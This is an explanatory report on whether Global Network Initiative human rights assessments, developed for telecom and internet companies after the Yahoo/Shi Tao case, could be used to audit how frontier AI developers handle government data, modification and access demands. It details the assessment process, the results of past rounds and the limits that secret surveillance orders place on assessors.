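# Whether human rights assessments of telecom and internet companies can be used to audit how frontier AI developers respond to governments

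## State demands on technology companies and the idea of an independent assessment

Governments routinely ask technology companies to hand over information about their users, take down what those users publish, or change how a product works. Outsiders have little evidence for judging whether a company resisted. The government usually prefers secrecy, either to protect an investigation or to avoid an argument about the demand. The company may be under a non-disclosure order, which legally prohibits it from revealing the existence or contents of a demand. Even without such an order, it may keep quiet because it fears for its licence, its contracts or its local staff. A company that gave way easily also has a motive to describe its response favourably.

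One answer is to let an outsider read the files but not publish them. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), founded in 2008, takes this approach. Its members are companies, civil society groups, investors and academics, and it sets principles on free expression and privacy. Every two to three years, an accredited outside firm, called the assessor, examines each member company and reports to GNI's board, which decides the outcome.

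GNI's founders had search engines and email services in mind. In 2025 and 2026, governments also made demands of frontier AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These demands only partly overlap with the earlier ones on search and email companies, and an assessment designed for email might not detect them.

### The Yahoo case and the founding of GNI

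On 20 April 2004, Shi Tao, a newspaper journalist in Hunan, China, used a Yahoo email account to send an organisation in New York the substance of a government directive on how the Chinese press should behave around the fifteenth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square crackdown. Two days later, Yahoo's Beijing office received the Beijing State Security Bureau's *Notice of Evidence Collection* (2004), a few lines under an official seal. The bureau requested the account's registration details, all login times, the matching IP addresses and relevant email content from 22 February onward. Yahoo complied. In April 2005 a court sentenced Shi to ten years in prison. The judges relied partly on Yahoo's customer information to place the sender at Shi's newspaper, as the Congressional-Executive Commission on China recorded in *Yahoo! Cited in Court Decision as Providing Evidence* (2005).

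Outsiders might never have learned of Yahoo's part without that line in the judgment. The company then gave them a wrong account. Its co-founder Jerry Yang said at a forum in September 2005 that Yahoo did not know why the police wanted such information. In February 2006 its general counsel, Michael Callahan, testified to Congress that Yahoo had known nothing about the nature of the investigation. But the police had written in the first sentence of their notice that they were investigating a suspected "illegal provision of state secrets to foreign entities". A copy of the notice appeared on a Chinese-language website in 2007. The human rights group Dui Hua translated it and judged it authentic. Its *Police Document Sheds Additional Light on Shi Tao Case* (2007) adds that Chinese police had earlier obtained user information from Yahoo about three other dissidents, presumably with similar notices.

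A congressional committee then investigated. Its chairman, Tom Lantos (2007), reported that Yahoo's lawyers in Beijing and a member of the team that prepared Callahan for his testimony had possessed the notice all along. Callahan never asked to see it. He learned six months after testifying that his statement was false, and did not correct it. Yahoo blamed a miscommunication. Lantos rejected that explanation and called the conduct negligent at best and deceptive at worst. He also found that Yahoo's headquarters had no process for reviewing Chinese demands of this kind.

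Yahoo's executives defended the handover by saying that the company could not ask employees in China to refuse a lawful order, according to JURIST's *Yahoo! defends China user data handover at US House hearing* (2007). This defence has some merit, since the employees would have faced the police and the executives would not. But it doesn't explain the false testimony. If Yahoo's account is true, a well-meaning lawyer at headquarters misinformed Congress about a document the company held because nobody was responsible for finding and reading it. An outsider who only asked Yahoo what had happened would have received the same wrong answer.

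Shi's case was the worst of several. Scientific American's *Google, Microsoft and Yahoo! join human rights initiative* reports that the industry had also been criticised for filtering search results in China and for Microsoft's closure of a blog by the media researcher Zhao Jing, who had criticised a purge of managers at a Beijing newspaper. Congress was also considering a bill that would have imposed human rights duties on American technology companies abroad. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a press freedom group that took part in the talks from the start, admitted that some of the non-profits feared the companies wanted a voluntary agreement as a token measure to ward off that bill.

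The talks took more than two years, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Our Approach*. EDRi's *Internet giants gather for freedom of speech* (2008) names the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, as one of the facilitators. On 28 October 2008 the members announced the initiative in *Diverse Coalition Launches New Effort to Respond to Government Censorship* (2008). The participating companies were Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. CPJ considered outside scrutiny essential to the scheme's credibility, but it wanted stronger enforcement and said the scheme would not prevent another case like Shi Tao's. Reporters Without Borders, another press freedom group, thought legislation would be better.

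The Global Network Initiative (GNI) has since grown to 125 members, according to its *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Companies, civil society, investors and academics form four constituencies with an equal voice. GNI's *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (2026) lists Verizon, MTN, the Wikimedia Foundation, Google, Meta and Zoom as the companies that completed an assessment in 2025. Google and Meta train large AI models. GNI's *Assessment FAQ* lists fifteen companies due for assessment in the current cycle, and Anthropic and OpenAI are not among them.

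### What a company owes its users when a government makes a demand

The general standard for companies is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. The principles say that states have a duty to protect people from human rights abuses, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and victims should have access to a remedy. Companies meet their responsibility through human rights due diligence, a continuing effort to find, prevent and account for harm their business may do to people's rights. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) wrote its own principles three years earlier and now applies them in light of the UN principles.

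The hard case is a government that legally orders a company to do what human rights law forbids. The Global Network Initiative says in *The Operation of the GNI Principles when Local Law Conflicts* that this question was at the core of its formation. EDRi, a European digital rights network, reported at the launch that members were bound to challenge demands that breach human rights law. The current text is softer. In *The GNI Principles*, the Global Network Initiative tells companies to obey applicable law and respect international human rights. When these conflict, a company should "avoid, minimize, or otherwise address" the harm and honour the international standard as far as it can. It should always consider the safety and liberty of its staff, which addresses Yahoo's point about its Beijing employees. Where it lacks operational control of a business, as Yahoo did after becoming a minority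 shareholder in Yahoo China, it need only make its best efforts. A company can therefore hand over the data and still comply, provided it tried to address the harm and honour the international standard. This makes the assessor's task harder than checking an outcome, because a company that tried and then complied leaves less evidence than one that refused.

To decide whether a demand breaches the international standard in the first place, GNI uses a test from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on such freedoms. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* sets it out in the form that the UN Human Rights Committee has given it:

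- Legality. The restriction must rest on a law that is public and precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it.
- Legitimate aim. The state may restrict expression only to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals.
- Necessity and proportionality. The state must show a specific threat and a direct and immediate connection between it and the expression, and must choose the least intrusive measure that would work.

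Much the same test applies to privacy, with an added emphasis on safeguards such as independent oversight.

The police notice to Yahoo can be tested for legality, legitimate aim and necessity. The police cited Article 45 of China's Criminal Procedure Law, so the demand had a basis in statute. But "state secrets" charges often served to punish dissent, as the Dui Hua Foundation observed, and a journalist could hardly know in advance what the offence covered. National security is a legitimate aim, but the secret here was an instruction to newspapers about an anniversary. On necessity, the police offered no facts and identified no threat, and they asked for two months of email when the message in question had been sent on a single evening.

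The demand therefore fails, most clearly on necessity. A company could have objected to its breadth, but the court used the IP address of one login, at 11.32 on the night of 20 April. A demand for that record alone would have seemed proportionate and would probably still have identified Shi. A company that focuses on narrowing requests, and an assessor who counts the narrowed ones, can both miss a case in which the problem was the purpose of the request.

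### Three kinds of demand, and what a model is

Here, a state demand is any order, request, contract condition or informal pressure by which a government tries to make a company do something. This definition is broad enough to cover the procurement rules and informal pressure that the Global Network Initiative's brief on AI counts among the ways governments intervene. The brief notes that informal pressure is often less transparent and harder to reconcile with the legality requirement.

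What governments want from an AI developer depends on what the developer has. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, able to write, reason, program and operate other software. Its core is a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly have the model predict text, measure the error and adjust the weights slightly. Later rounds of training reward the kinds of answer the developer prefers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and let customers use the models over the internet. Other developers publish their weights, and then have no record of who uses the model and cannot switch it off.

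A data demand is a demand for information about users or for what they wrote. Yahoo received demands of this kind, but an AI developer may hold much more data. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) reports on a GNI discussion in which Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology listed prompts, whole conversation histories and the system's inferences about the user. An AI agent connected to someone's email or browser may also have access to private messages, screenshots and login credentials. Police can also start from a particular prompt and ask who typed it. Whether the developer can answer depends on what it chose to keep and whether it can link the record to a person, so storage decisions that engineers made years earlier may affect the outcome more than any lawyer's objection.

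In a modification demand, the state wants the company to change how a product or model behaves or to build a special version of it. Suppose a government wants a chatbot to stop discussing a banned political party. The developer can comply in three ways, which it can also combine.

The developer can train the model further on examples of the answers the government wants. This changes the model's weights and may affect its answers on other subjects. It is hard to detect afterwards because nobody can reliably identify a political instruction from billions of altered weights. The developer can instead write instructions that the model receives before each conversation and that users normally do not see. Staff can change these instructions in minutes, and an assessor can read them. The last option is a filter, a separate program that screens questions or answers and blocks some of them without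 changing the model. An assessor could test a filter directly by sending it questions about the party. To check for a change made in training, the assessor would need the training records or the older version of the model for comparison.

An access demand is a demand to use or inspect a model, or to decide who else may use it. Yahoo's case involved nothing comparable. In 2026 Anthropic disabled its Mythos and Fable models on the Trump administration's order, as Aldane reports in *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a second improvised intervention that summer, over OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

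The Global Network Initiative (GNI) standard fits such demands loosely. Its principles cover only free expression and privacy, and they protect the individual users of publicly available communications services. Someone who loses a tool for writing and research can perhaps claim a loss of expression, but a hospital or foreign ministry that loses the same tool has a different complaint. GNI came nearest to offering guidance when it wrote about export controls on AI chips. It said that their effects on expression are indirect and diffuse, which makes the "direct and immediate connection" hard to establish, but that they reach so many people that they call for especially careful proportionality analysis. This is sensible advice to a government, but it gives an assessor little basis for judging a company that had a few hours to comply.

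### Five questions for each case

Whether an outside assessment could have worked in a given case depends on five questions. A failure on an early question usually makes the answers to the later ones useless.

1. Was the demand recorded? Yahoo's Beijing office had a sealed notice with a date and a reference number. A telephone call to an executive, or a remark during contract negotiations, may leave nothing for an assessor to find.

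2. Could an assessor lawfully see it? A company under a non-disclosure order may be unable to show the demand to anyone, however willing it is. GNI accredits its assessors and makes them protect confidential material, but accreditation by a private body does not lift a legal prohibition.

3. Was there a standard to judge the response by? Yang told the 2005 forum that Yahoo supplied information when it received proper documents and court orders, in keeping with its privacy policy and local rules. Measured against that, its staff did nothing wrong in Shi's case. The three-part test gives a different result. No comparable test has yet settled when a developer should refuse to retrain a model or to cut off a class of customers.

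4. Could the assessor check what was actually done? A file may show that the company's lawyers objected while its engineers delivered everything. In its FAQ the Global Network Initiative concedes that its board cannot determine whether a company acted properly on each of the thousands of requests it receives in a year, so assessors examine a small selection. With an AI model they would also have to establish what the system did before and after the demand, which is a technical job as well as a legal one.

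5. Could anyone act on a bad finding? GNI's board can set corrective steps, place a company under special review or, at the limit, end its membership. That matters to a company that values belonging. By comparison, the committee under Lantos had the authority of Congress behind it and established the facts in detail, and at the time of the hearing Yahoo had still disciplined nobody and changed none of its procedures.

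## How a Global Network Initiative assessment works, and what the 2021/22 round found

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) publishes its instructions to assessors in the 69-page *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024), which covers every stage from a new member's self-assessment to the words a company may use when it announces its result. The company under assessment controls more of the process than the word "independent" suggests. Outsiders also have some real power, mostly over which cases are examined and over the vote.

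### Hiring the assessor

After a year of membership, a company answers the Toolkit's questions about its own policies and presents the answers to GNI's board. This self-assessment produces no verdict, but it prepares the company for its first independent assessment and lets board members name the issues they want that assessment to cover.

GNI accredits the firms that may carry out the independent assessments. An applicant submits the CVs of its proposed lead assessors, attests that it is independent and competent, sends its people to GNI's training and signs a master agreement with GNI. In its FAQ, GNI also describes a gifts policy and a cooling-off period. For 12 months after an assessment, the assessors may not take a job with the company or do other GNI-related work for it. The ban expires before the next assessment, and it does not stop the company from hiring the same assessors again.

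The company picks its assessor from the accredited pool and signs a separate contract with it. The contract sets the price, payment terms, timetable and geographical scope, and can add confidentiality duties beyond those in the master agreement. Financial auditors work under much the same arrangement, and in both cases a firm that hopes for repeat business has a reason not to upset its client. As a safeguard, any GNI member or GNI's executive director can object to the choice of assessor on grounds of independence, and the board then decides by simple majority.

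If the contract's clause on geographical scope is narrow, the assessment of a company that operates in a hundred countries could leave out the most difficult ones. GNI limits this risk by having the assessor explain in the report which regions and lines of business affect free expression and privacy enough to be included. Board members who notice a gap can then ask about it.

### The process review

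In the process review, the assessor checks whether the company has suitable policies, staff and procedures. The questions cover governance, due diligence, the handling of government demands, and openness towards users and the public. Most need only short answers. GNI suggests 50 words on how the board oversees the work and 500 on how the company responds to governments.

The 500-word question is the most important one for state demands. It asks whether company policy does five things:

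- requires governments to follow their own laws and legal procedures;
- requests a clear written statement of the legal basis for a demand;
- tells staff what to do when a government puts nothing in writing or ignores procedure;
- requires staff to interpret demands narrowly and confine compliance to the territory of the government concerned;
- requires detailed records of every incoming demand.

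The company then answers yes or no on whether it has procedures for seeking clarification, asking outside bodies for help and going to court. It can truthfully answer yes on all three without having gone to court during the period, because the question is only whether a procedure exists.

GNI lets each company choose whether it or the assessor writes the first draft of the process review. Only the assessor may write the opening section, which covers the scope of the work and access to information, and the closing section, which covers concerns and recommendations. When the company drafts the rest, the assessor verifies it by asking further questions and requesting evidence, and remains responsible for the final text. In later assessments, the company can reuse earlier answers word for word if the assessor notes that nothing material has changed.

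This saves money, and a company's lawyers know its procedures better than any outsider. But whoever drafts an account decides what goes into it, and an assessor who checks a finished text will find errors more easily than omissions.

### Choosing the cases

A case study examines one episode, or a group of similar ones, to see how the company's procedures worked in practice. Most assessments include eight case studies. GNI suggests that four concern specific government demands, two about free expression and two about privacy. It strongly suggests at least two more on due diligence, to show whether the company's own risk studies changed any decision. For the remaining two or so, GNI recommends topics such as the company's lobbying of governments or its complaints procedure for users. The mix can vary with the type of business. For example, a maker of network equipment seldom receives demands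 directly, so its cases tend to concern whom it sells to.

GNI also wants the company to include demands it rejected, questioned or challenged in court, as well as those it obeyed.

To select the cases, GNI's non-company members first write general guidance, and a working group of them then draws up a list of suggested cases for each company. The group discusses the list with the company and its assessor in a call. The company also proposes cases. The assessor considers both lists, and may draw on its own knowledge of where the company faces the greatest difficulty, before agreeing the final selection with the company. If they leave out a case that the working group recommended, the assessor must name it in the report and explain why.

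That last rule is the outsiders' best protection, because the working group cannot require a case to be included but can make sure that the people who vote will see which cases are missing. However, the explanation appears only in the confidential report.

However, outsiders can only suggest cases they have heard of. Yahoo's disclosure of Shi Tao's records became known in 2005 because a court judgment mentioned it. After that, a working group could have put the case on its list, and an assessor following the present rules would have had a good chance of correcting Yahoo's story, because GNI wants case studies to rest on original documents and interviews with the people who dealt with the demand, and Yahoo's lawyers in Beijing had the police notice. Before the judgment, Yahoo and a firm it was paying would have chosen the cases, and nothing would have prompted either of them to look at that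 file.

GNI also discourages everyone involved from selecting cases that the company cannot describe in enough detail for a useful discussion. This is sensible, since reviewers can learn little from a case without its facts, but it makes the assessment less likely to cover demands under non-disclosure orders, which may be the ones that most need an outside check.

### From draft report to verdict

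GNI allows a company to withhold material from the assessor because of legal bans on disclosure, lawyer-client privilege, users' privacy, contractual obligations or competitive concerns. The company must tell the assessor as precisely as it can what it is withholding. The assessor must then state in the report whether it saw enough to carry out the assessment, and comment on any withholding that materially affected it.

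The company reviews the first draft and can correct errors, suggest revisions and mark information for removal. The assessor then prepares a final draft, and the company may check it again for accuracy and remove material "due to confidentiality or other agreed reasons". The assessor needs the company's express permission to include any non-public information. GNI's outside lawyers then check the report for antitrust problems, because the company's competitors will read it.

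Under the rules in force since 2024, a task force drawn from GNI's Accountability Committee, which has members from all four constituencies, reads the report first. The task force has three weeks to read it through a secure portal and cannot download or print it. It then meets the company and the assessor for at least an hour. The assessor has usually seen more than the report contains but may not disclose anything beyond it, and the reviewers may not ask questions designed to elicit that information. If the company has removed a fact from the report, the reviewers therefore cannot learn it from the assessor, the only outsider who knows it.

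The assessor leaves before the task force decides, and the company under assessment does not vote. In GNI's template the task force has twelve votes: six for companies, three for NGOs, two for academics and one for an investor. A verdict needs eight votes, including at least half of each group, so the companies cannot clear one of their own without help. Two of the three NGOs could block a favourable verdict, as could the lone investor. Four company members could block an unfavourable one. The template has a box for each verdict but no way to record a deadlock.

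GNI's board makes the final decision. If it accepts a favourable recommendation unchanged, the process ends. If the recommendation is unfavourable, the company, the assessor and the reviewers attend the board's meeting. When an assessor reports a compliance problem, the company must write a corrective plan with a timetable and report on its progress. The board can also place a company under special review for 120 days and extend that period.

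The public learns much less. GNI announces the verdict with a summary of progress and lessons, from which the company can exclude any non-public information about itself. The company should also publish its own account of the outcome within six months, in any format. GNI asks companies not to use words such as "compliance" or "pass" in these announcements, because the verdict means only that the company is trying in good faith to apply the principles and is improving.

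### The 2021/22 round in numbers

GNI's fourth round of assessments ran under an earlier version of these rules, in which the full board read the reports and voted. The Global Network Initiative's *The GNI Principles at Work* gives the results. The round covered policies and cases from October 2019 to October 2021 at eleven companies:

- five telecom operators: BT, Orange, Telenor, Telia and Vodafone;
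- four internet companies: Google, Meta, Microsoft and Yahoo;
- two equipment makers: Ericsson and Nokia.

They hired six of the eleven accredited assessors, among them the accountants Deloitte and the law firms Foley Hoag and Venable.

According to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023), the assessors conducted 114 interviews and examined 88 cases and thousands of pages of documents. That is about ten interviews per company, though the group included Google and Microsoft, each with more than 170,000 employees. Of the 88 cases, 68 were included in response to suggestions from GNI's non-company members, so the companies did not simply pick their own examples.

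The board found in favour of all eleven.

GNI's count of the cases does not quite add up. Its list by company gives 88, mostly eight each, with seven for Telenor and nine for Vodafone. Its chart by subject gives 39 cases about specific government requests and 44 about the broader context of the company's operations, which makes 83. The smaller categories have totals of their own:

| How GNI groups the cases | Total GNI states | Sum of the parts |
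|---|---|---|
| By company | 88 | 88 |
| By how restrictive the country is | none | 96 |
| Specific government requests | 39 | 43 |
| Broader context of operations | 44 | 51 |

The parts probably exceed the totals because some cases are counted twice. Among the specific requests, GNI lists 21 cases on privacy, 20 on free expression and 2 on both, which add up to 43. If the 21 and the 20 each already include the two mixed cases, the total is 39. But double counting doesn't account for why 39 and 44 add up to 83, five short of 88. Using 43 instead of 39 still leaves the sum one short. GNI doesn't explain the discrepancies, and some cases may be missing from the chart.

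The discrepancy is small, and on either figure fewer than half of the cases examined a specific demand. GNI's figure of 39 works out to between three and four such cases per company over two years, a period in which GNI says a single company may have received thousands of demands.

### What the assessors saw

All the assessors told the board that they had enough information. Some could not see particular documents, so they instead interviewed senior managers, sent written questions, compared incoming requests with the company's replies or read secure files on an employee's screen. These methods are probably adequate for judging whether a procedure exists and whether staff know it. They provide weaker evidence that the company followed the procedure in the cases the assessor could not see.

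The Global Network Initiative describes each company's procedures, and some are quite specific. At BT, staff must complete formal training and work alongside an experienced colleague before they can handle each type of police request. A committee co-chaired by members of BT's board must approve any request for data that is not aimed at particular people. BT records every request and the decisions on it. Procedures like these would have mattered in Shi Tao's case, since Yahoo's headquarters had no process for reviewing such demands. But BT's committee would not automatically have reviewed the request for his account either, because it was aimed at a particular person.

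Google's procedure for censorship demands is to insist on a written request, interpret it narrowly and remove the content only in the country whose law requires it. Google then notifies the user and sends a copy of the notice to Lumen, a public database at Harvard University, unless a court or a law forbids this. Outsiders can check part of this procedure, which is rare.

At Orange, a demand counts as a major event if it affects a large number of customers at once, as an order to shut down a network would. Local staff must report such events to regional management and to the group's chief legal officer. Under the policy as it stood when it was assessed, a demand concerning one journalist would not have qualified. The assessors praised the policy but recommended extending it to other scenarios.

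The round also showed how far governments had moved beyond written orders about a single account. GNI lists fourteen types of pressure, including threats of legislation or prosecution to make a company cooperate, and laws that force a company to place employees in the country, where the police can reach them. Governments also send complaints through a platform's ordinary reporting tools, so that the company removes the material under its own terms of service, without a legal order.

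Several of the fourteen bypass the company. In what GNI calls direct access, a government taps the data stream itself and does not have to ask or inform the operator. Governments also buy personal data from brokers and break into phones with spyware. A company that records every demand it receives may therefore have no record of these methods.

Sometimes the parent company doesn't know about a demand either, because local law prohibits its subsidiary from telling headquarters. One recommendation was that company policies should address this situation. An assessor who works from headquarters' files would find no record of such a demand.

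### What the companies changed

The assessors made 66 recommendations and the board added 6. The largest group of the assessors' recommendations, 24, concerned governance, such as training, staffing and what company boards are told. Another 17 concerned openness and engagement, and 12 concerned due diligence. Only 13 concerned how companies handle free expression and privacy in practice, the category that includes their responses to government demands.

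The recommendations are not binding. A company can reject one or address the problem another way, but it must explain why at the next assessment. The reviewers then check how earlier recommendations were handled, and GNI treats the company's engagement with them as an important factor in the assessment's result.

Companies acted on some of the recommendations from the previous (2018/19) round. Google formalized its human rights work under a global head who reports to a vice president, and developed training for the teams that deal with governments and with content. Orange published more in its transparency report, including examples of cases. Microsoft and its subsidiary LinkedIn began to share what they learned from handling government requests. Vodafone introduced controls to check whether its national companies followed the group's policy on police requests.

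Vodafone's change is the most useful of these for judging conduct, because it produces evidence about what staff do. In 2021/22 Meta's assessors similarly recommended spot checks or internal audits of its responses to government demands. Nokia's assessors worried that staff settled human rights questions informally and left gaps in the record. Both issues affect whether the next assessor will have reliable evidence to examine.

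It is harder to tell whether any of this changed outcomes for users. The company summaries describe procedures and staffing, but they do not show that a company refused a demand it would earlier have obeyed, or handed over less data than it would have before. A better-trained legal team plausibly does both, though GNI has published no before-and-after comparison.

### The published cases and their limits

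The main report appeared in October 2023 without any case studies, and a supplement followed four months later. According to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases Case Studies from the Fourth Assessment Cycle* (2024), GNI left out some cases, including many of the most sensitive, and abridged those it published. The cuts removed details of the episodes and of the reviewers' discussions about them. Readers therefore cannot see which responses the board found troubling.

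GNI states on its *Assessment Reports* page that it aggregates cases and anonymises some of them to preserve companies' ability to keep pushing back. A company loses room to resist if governments can study how it does so. Suppose a telecom operator avoids a shutdown order by insisting on a signature that officials are reluctant to give. If GNI publishes this, the ministry will have the signature ready next time, and the local manager who asked for it may be in trouble.

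GNI also warns that the cases are not a representative sample, so nobody can infer from them how a company treats its other demands. It adds that the assessment "does not judge how a company handled any individual case". Reviewers use the cases to understand how the company's systems work.

The second warning conflicts slightly with the Toolkit, under which the verdict takes into account how the company acted in specific cases. They are consistent if a case counts only as evidence about the company's system. A company that gave a dissident's messages to the police after a careful review could then receive a favourable verdict, while one that refused the same demand on a manager's whim might receive a recommendation to improve its procedures. This is a defensible way to assess an organisation, but users cannot learn from the verdict whether the company gave way when it should have resisted,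 which is what they most want to know.

### How much a favourable verdict means

All eleven verdicts were favourable, and a sceptic will conclude that the test is too easy. The companies choose and pay their assessors, may write the first draft and can remove material from the final draft. Other companies, which will face the same review, hold many of the votes. The standard rewards effort and improvement, so a company that starts badly can meet it by improving somewhat, even if its practices remain poor. When GNI was founded, the Committee to Protect Journalists wanted stronger enforcement than the members had agreed to.

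GNI acknowledges that the recommendations covered similar themes to those of earlier rounds, and takes this as a sign that improvement is a continuous process. A sceptic could equally conclude that companies were not fixing the problems. To decide between the two, we would need to know whether a given company received the same advice twice, which GNI's summary by theme does not show.

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) defends its standard of good faith and improvement by arguing that a fixed rating would soon be out of date, because technology, law and government tactics keep changing. The standard also has to cover companies as different as a search engine and a maker of radio masts. GNI's FAQ describes the process as a combination of accountability and shared learning. Confidentiality helps with the learning, because a company will describe mistakes in a closed meeting that it would never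 describe in public. It also lets civil society groups and investors hear about government demands that no transparency report would contain.

The unanimous result is also weaker evidence of leniency than it looks, because membership is voluntary and a company that expected to fail could stay out. Eleven passes are equally compatible with a fairly demanding test and an undemanding one. The main difficulty is that outsiders cannot use a verdict every company receives to tell strong performers from weak ones.

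There is a persuasive case for keeping details about countries, officials, users and tactics confidential, but it doesn't cover everything that GNI keeps private. The board voted confidentially, and GNI published only the result. It could release the tally, or the number of outside suggestions that each company declined, without endangering anybody. It could also report how often assessors noted that a company had withheld relevant material. Any of these would help readers distinguish between the eleven companies, which currently all have the same sentence next to their names.

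### The fifth round

GNI revised the process for its fifth round, which began in July 2024. Previously, according to GNI's *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment*, the board alone reviewed the reports, and all the companies went through assessment at roughly the same time. For the fifth round, GNI added the committee stage described above and divided the companies into three groups, with newcomers in late 2024 and the others in the first and second halves of 2025.

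The fourth round covered events up to October 2021. Under the new timetable, the next period starts in April 2022 for returning companies in the second group and in October 2022 for those in the third. GNI calls the time in between a gap period and admits cases from it only by exception. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, inside the gap for both groups, so some of the hardest decisions telecom and internet companies had faced in years fell outside the normal scope of either round. Non-company members can still propose such cases under the exception.

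Companies can now also present a difficult case to the committee before their assessment, which GNI calls a tabletop exercise. The company gets advice sooner, perhaps while it can still use it. If it later includes the case among the eight in its assessment, the assessor checks whether the presentation was accurate and complete, and whether the advice had any effect. The drawback is that committee members may later vote on a company that followed their advice.

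Min Aung, who manages GNI's assessments, describes the other main changes in *Adapting GNI's Assessment Process to Meet Evolving Expectations* (2024). Assessors may now rely on audits the law already requires. For example, if the EU's Digital Services Act obliges a large platform to commission an independent audit of its risk management, the GNI assessor can use that audit to verify the platform's due diligence. GNI has written guidance on which of its requirements a company can meet this way, but keeps it confidential, partly to protect employees in restrictive countries. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which findings the assessor established and which it took from another auditor. GNI also gave assessors separate guidance for different types of service, as assessors in the fourth round had recommended.

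The fifth round places more emphasis on indirect pressure. *Addressing New Trends in Platform Governance and Information Integrity in GNI Assessments* (Aung 2024) lists examples such as laws that require automated filtering or age checks, and government complaints made under a platform's terms of service. GNI encouraged assessors to look for evidence that companies count such complaints in their transparency reports and offer a remedy to users whose posts they wrongly removed. This would help create a partial record of demands that arrive without a legal order. State control of AI services is also on the list of possible subjects.

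BT and Vodafone, which received favourable verdicts in 2021/22, are not among the fifteen companies due for assessment in this round. Under the current Toolkit, GNI publishes each verdict in its annual report for the year the company finishes its assessment, without waiting for the rest of the round. GNI released its 2025 annual report on 4 November 2026, according to its *News & Media Releases*.

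## Secret surveillance orders and the first assessments of Google, Microsoft and Yahoo

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) assessed its three founding companies, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, in stages. Outside firms first checked whether the companies had suitable policies and procedures. According to GNI's *First Independent Assessments of GNI Founding Companies Completed* (2012), its members from civil society, universities and investment firms found this work rigorous and credible.

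The next stage was harder, because assessors would examine how the companies had handled real demands. The Global Network Initiative's *2012 Annual Report* says that designing this stage took longer than expected. Nobody had settled how to find cases, whether to include unresolved ones, or what to do about confidential legal advice. GNI accredited all five firms that applied, and the companies used three: the law firm Foley Hoag and the accountants KPMG and PwC.

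*Tech Companies Increase Transparency to Protect Free Expression*, by PEN American Center, dates the assessors' work to early 2013. PEN, a writers' organisation, joined GNI later that year. In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts communications. The documents described PRISM, a programme for collecting users' messages from companies including Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook, and BULLRUN, an effort to defeat encryption. GNI was about to publish its verdict on Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, and its assessors had seen nothing of either programme.

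### What US law stops a company from showing an assessor

The FBI can issue a national security letter without a judge's approval. The FBI can use the letter to obtain records such as a customer's name, address and billing history, but not the text of messages. If a senior FBI official certifies that disclosure could endanger national security, an investigation, diplomatic relations or someone's safety, the company may not reveal that it received the letter. The statute still lets the company tell the people it needs in order to comply, a lawyer advising it on the letter, and anyone else the FBI approves.

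An accountant from KPMG fits neither of the first two exceptions and would need the FBI's permission. A lawyer from Foley Hoag probably would too, because a lawyer hired to assess a company is not advising it on how to answer the letter.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) also allows the government to collect the content of messages. To monitor a particular target, the government applies to a court that meets in secret. Under Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, the court approves general procedures, usually once a year. Officials then choose foreign targets abroad and direct companies to supply the targets' communications. PRISM relied on Section 702.

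A company that receives a FISA order must help in a way that keeps the surveillance secret, and must keep its records of the surveillance under security rules the government has approved. These records are normally classified, so an assessor would need both a security clearance and the government's consent to see them. The statute sets no end date for the secrecy.

A company can still tell an assessor who handles classified demands and how it trains them, and it can show its encryption practices and any public court filings. But the assessor cannot find out whether an order arrived, how many people it covered or whether the company objected, and so cannot test the company's process against an actual case.

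### The Electronic Frontier Foundation leaves

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group that had helped found GNI, resigned from it on 10 October 2013. In its letter, EFF (2013) made two separate arguments.

The first concerned candour between members. GNI depends on companies telling human rights groups, in confidence, how their systems protect users and the limits of that protection. EFF now knew that the companies could not mention some of the orders they had received, so it was unwilling to sign joint statements that relied on shared knowledge of the companies' products and internal processes.

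EFF also did not believe that audits, "no matter how independent", would uncover the weaknesses that governments create when they operate in secret. In its press release, EFF said it could no longer stand behind the credibility of GNI's assessments of Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, although it had counted those assessments among the initiative's most significant achievements.

EFF acknowledged that many people in the industry disliked the government's interference, and it credited GNI with helping make companies more aware of censorship and surveillance. It did not accuse the companies of bad faith, and it offered to keep working with GNI from outside.

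In an emailed response quoted in Computerworld's *NSA surveillance revelations prompt EFF resignation from Global Network Initiative*, GNI said that the disclosures highlighted "the constraints government secrecy imposes on companies", that its members were calling for governments to be more open, and that its work therefore mattered more than ever. In September it had asked 21 governments, including those of the US and the UK, to report on their surveillance requests and let companies do the same. In November it backed a letter from six technology companies to US senators. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Applauds Tech Company Letter on Surveillance Reforms* (2013) says that reform should also protect the privacy of people outside the US.

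### The January 2014 report

On 8 January 2014 GNI announced favourable verdicts, which it then called findings of compliance, on all three companies. *GNI Report Finds Google, Microsoft, and Yahoo Compliant with Free Expression* (Global Network Initiative, 2014) does not give the number of cases. The next round, in 2015/16, covered 59 cases at five companies, or about twelve each (Global Network Initiative, 2016).

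The cases concerned blocked websites, orders to remove content, requests for user information and similar demands. Human Rights Watch (2014), which had a seat on GNI's board, describes a case in which a government authority asked a company to hide a news story from search results in the authority's country. The company asked for the legal basis, received no reply and did not hide the story. This is useful evidence that a procedure worked, though the authority's silence made the case easy.

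The assessors also urged companies to consider human rights before buying other firms and, if the law permits, to tell users when handing over their data. Elonnai Hickok of the Centre for Internet and Society, a GNI member in Bangalore, lists a further recommendation that companies give access to user data only to employees who need it. This also reduces the number of people who could quietly carry out a secret order.

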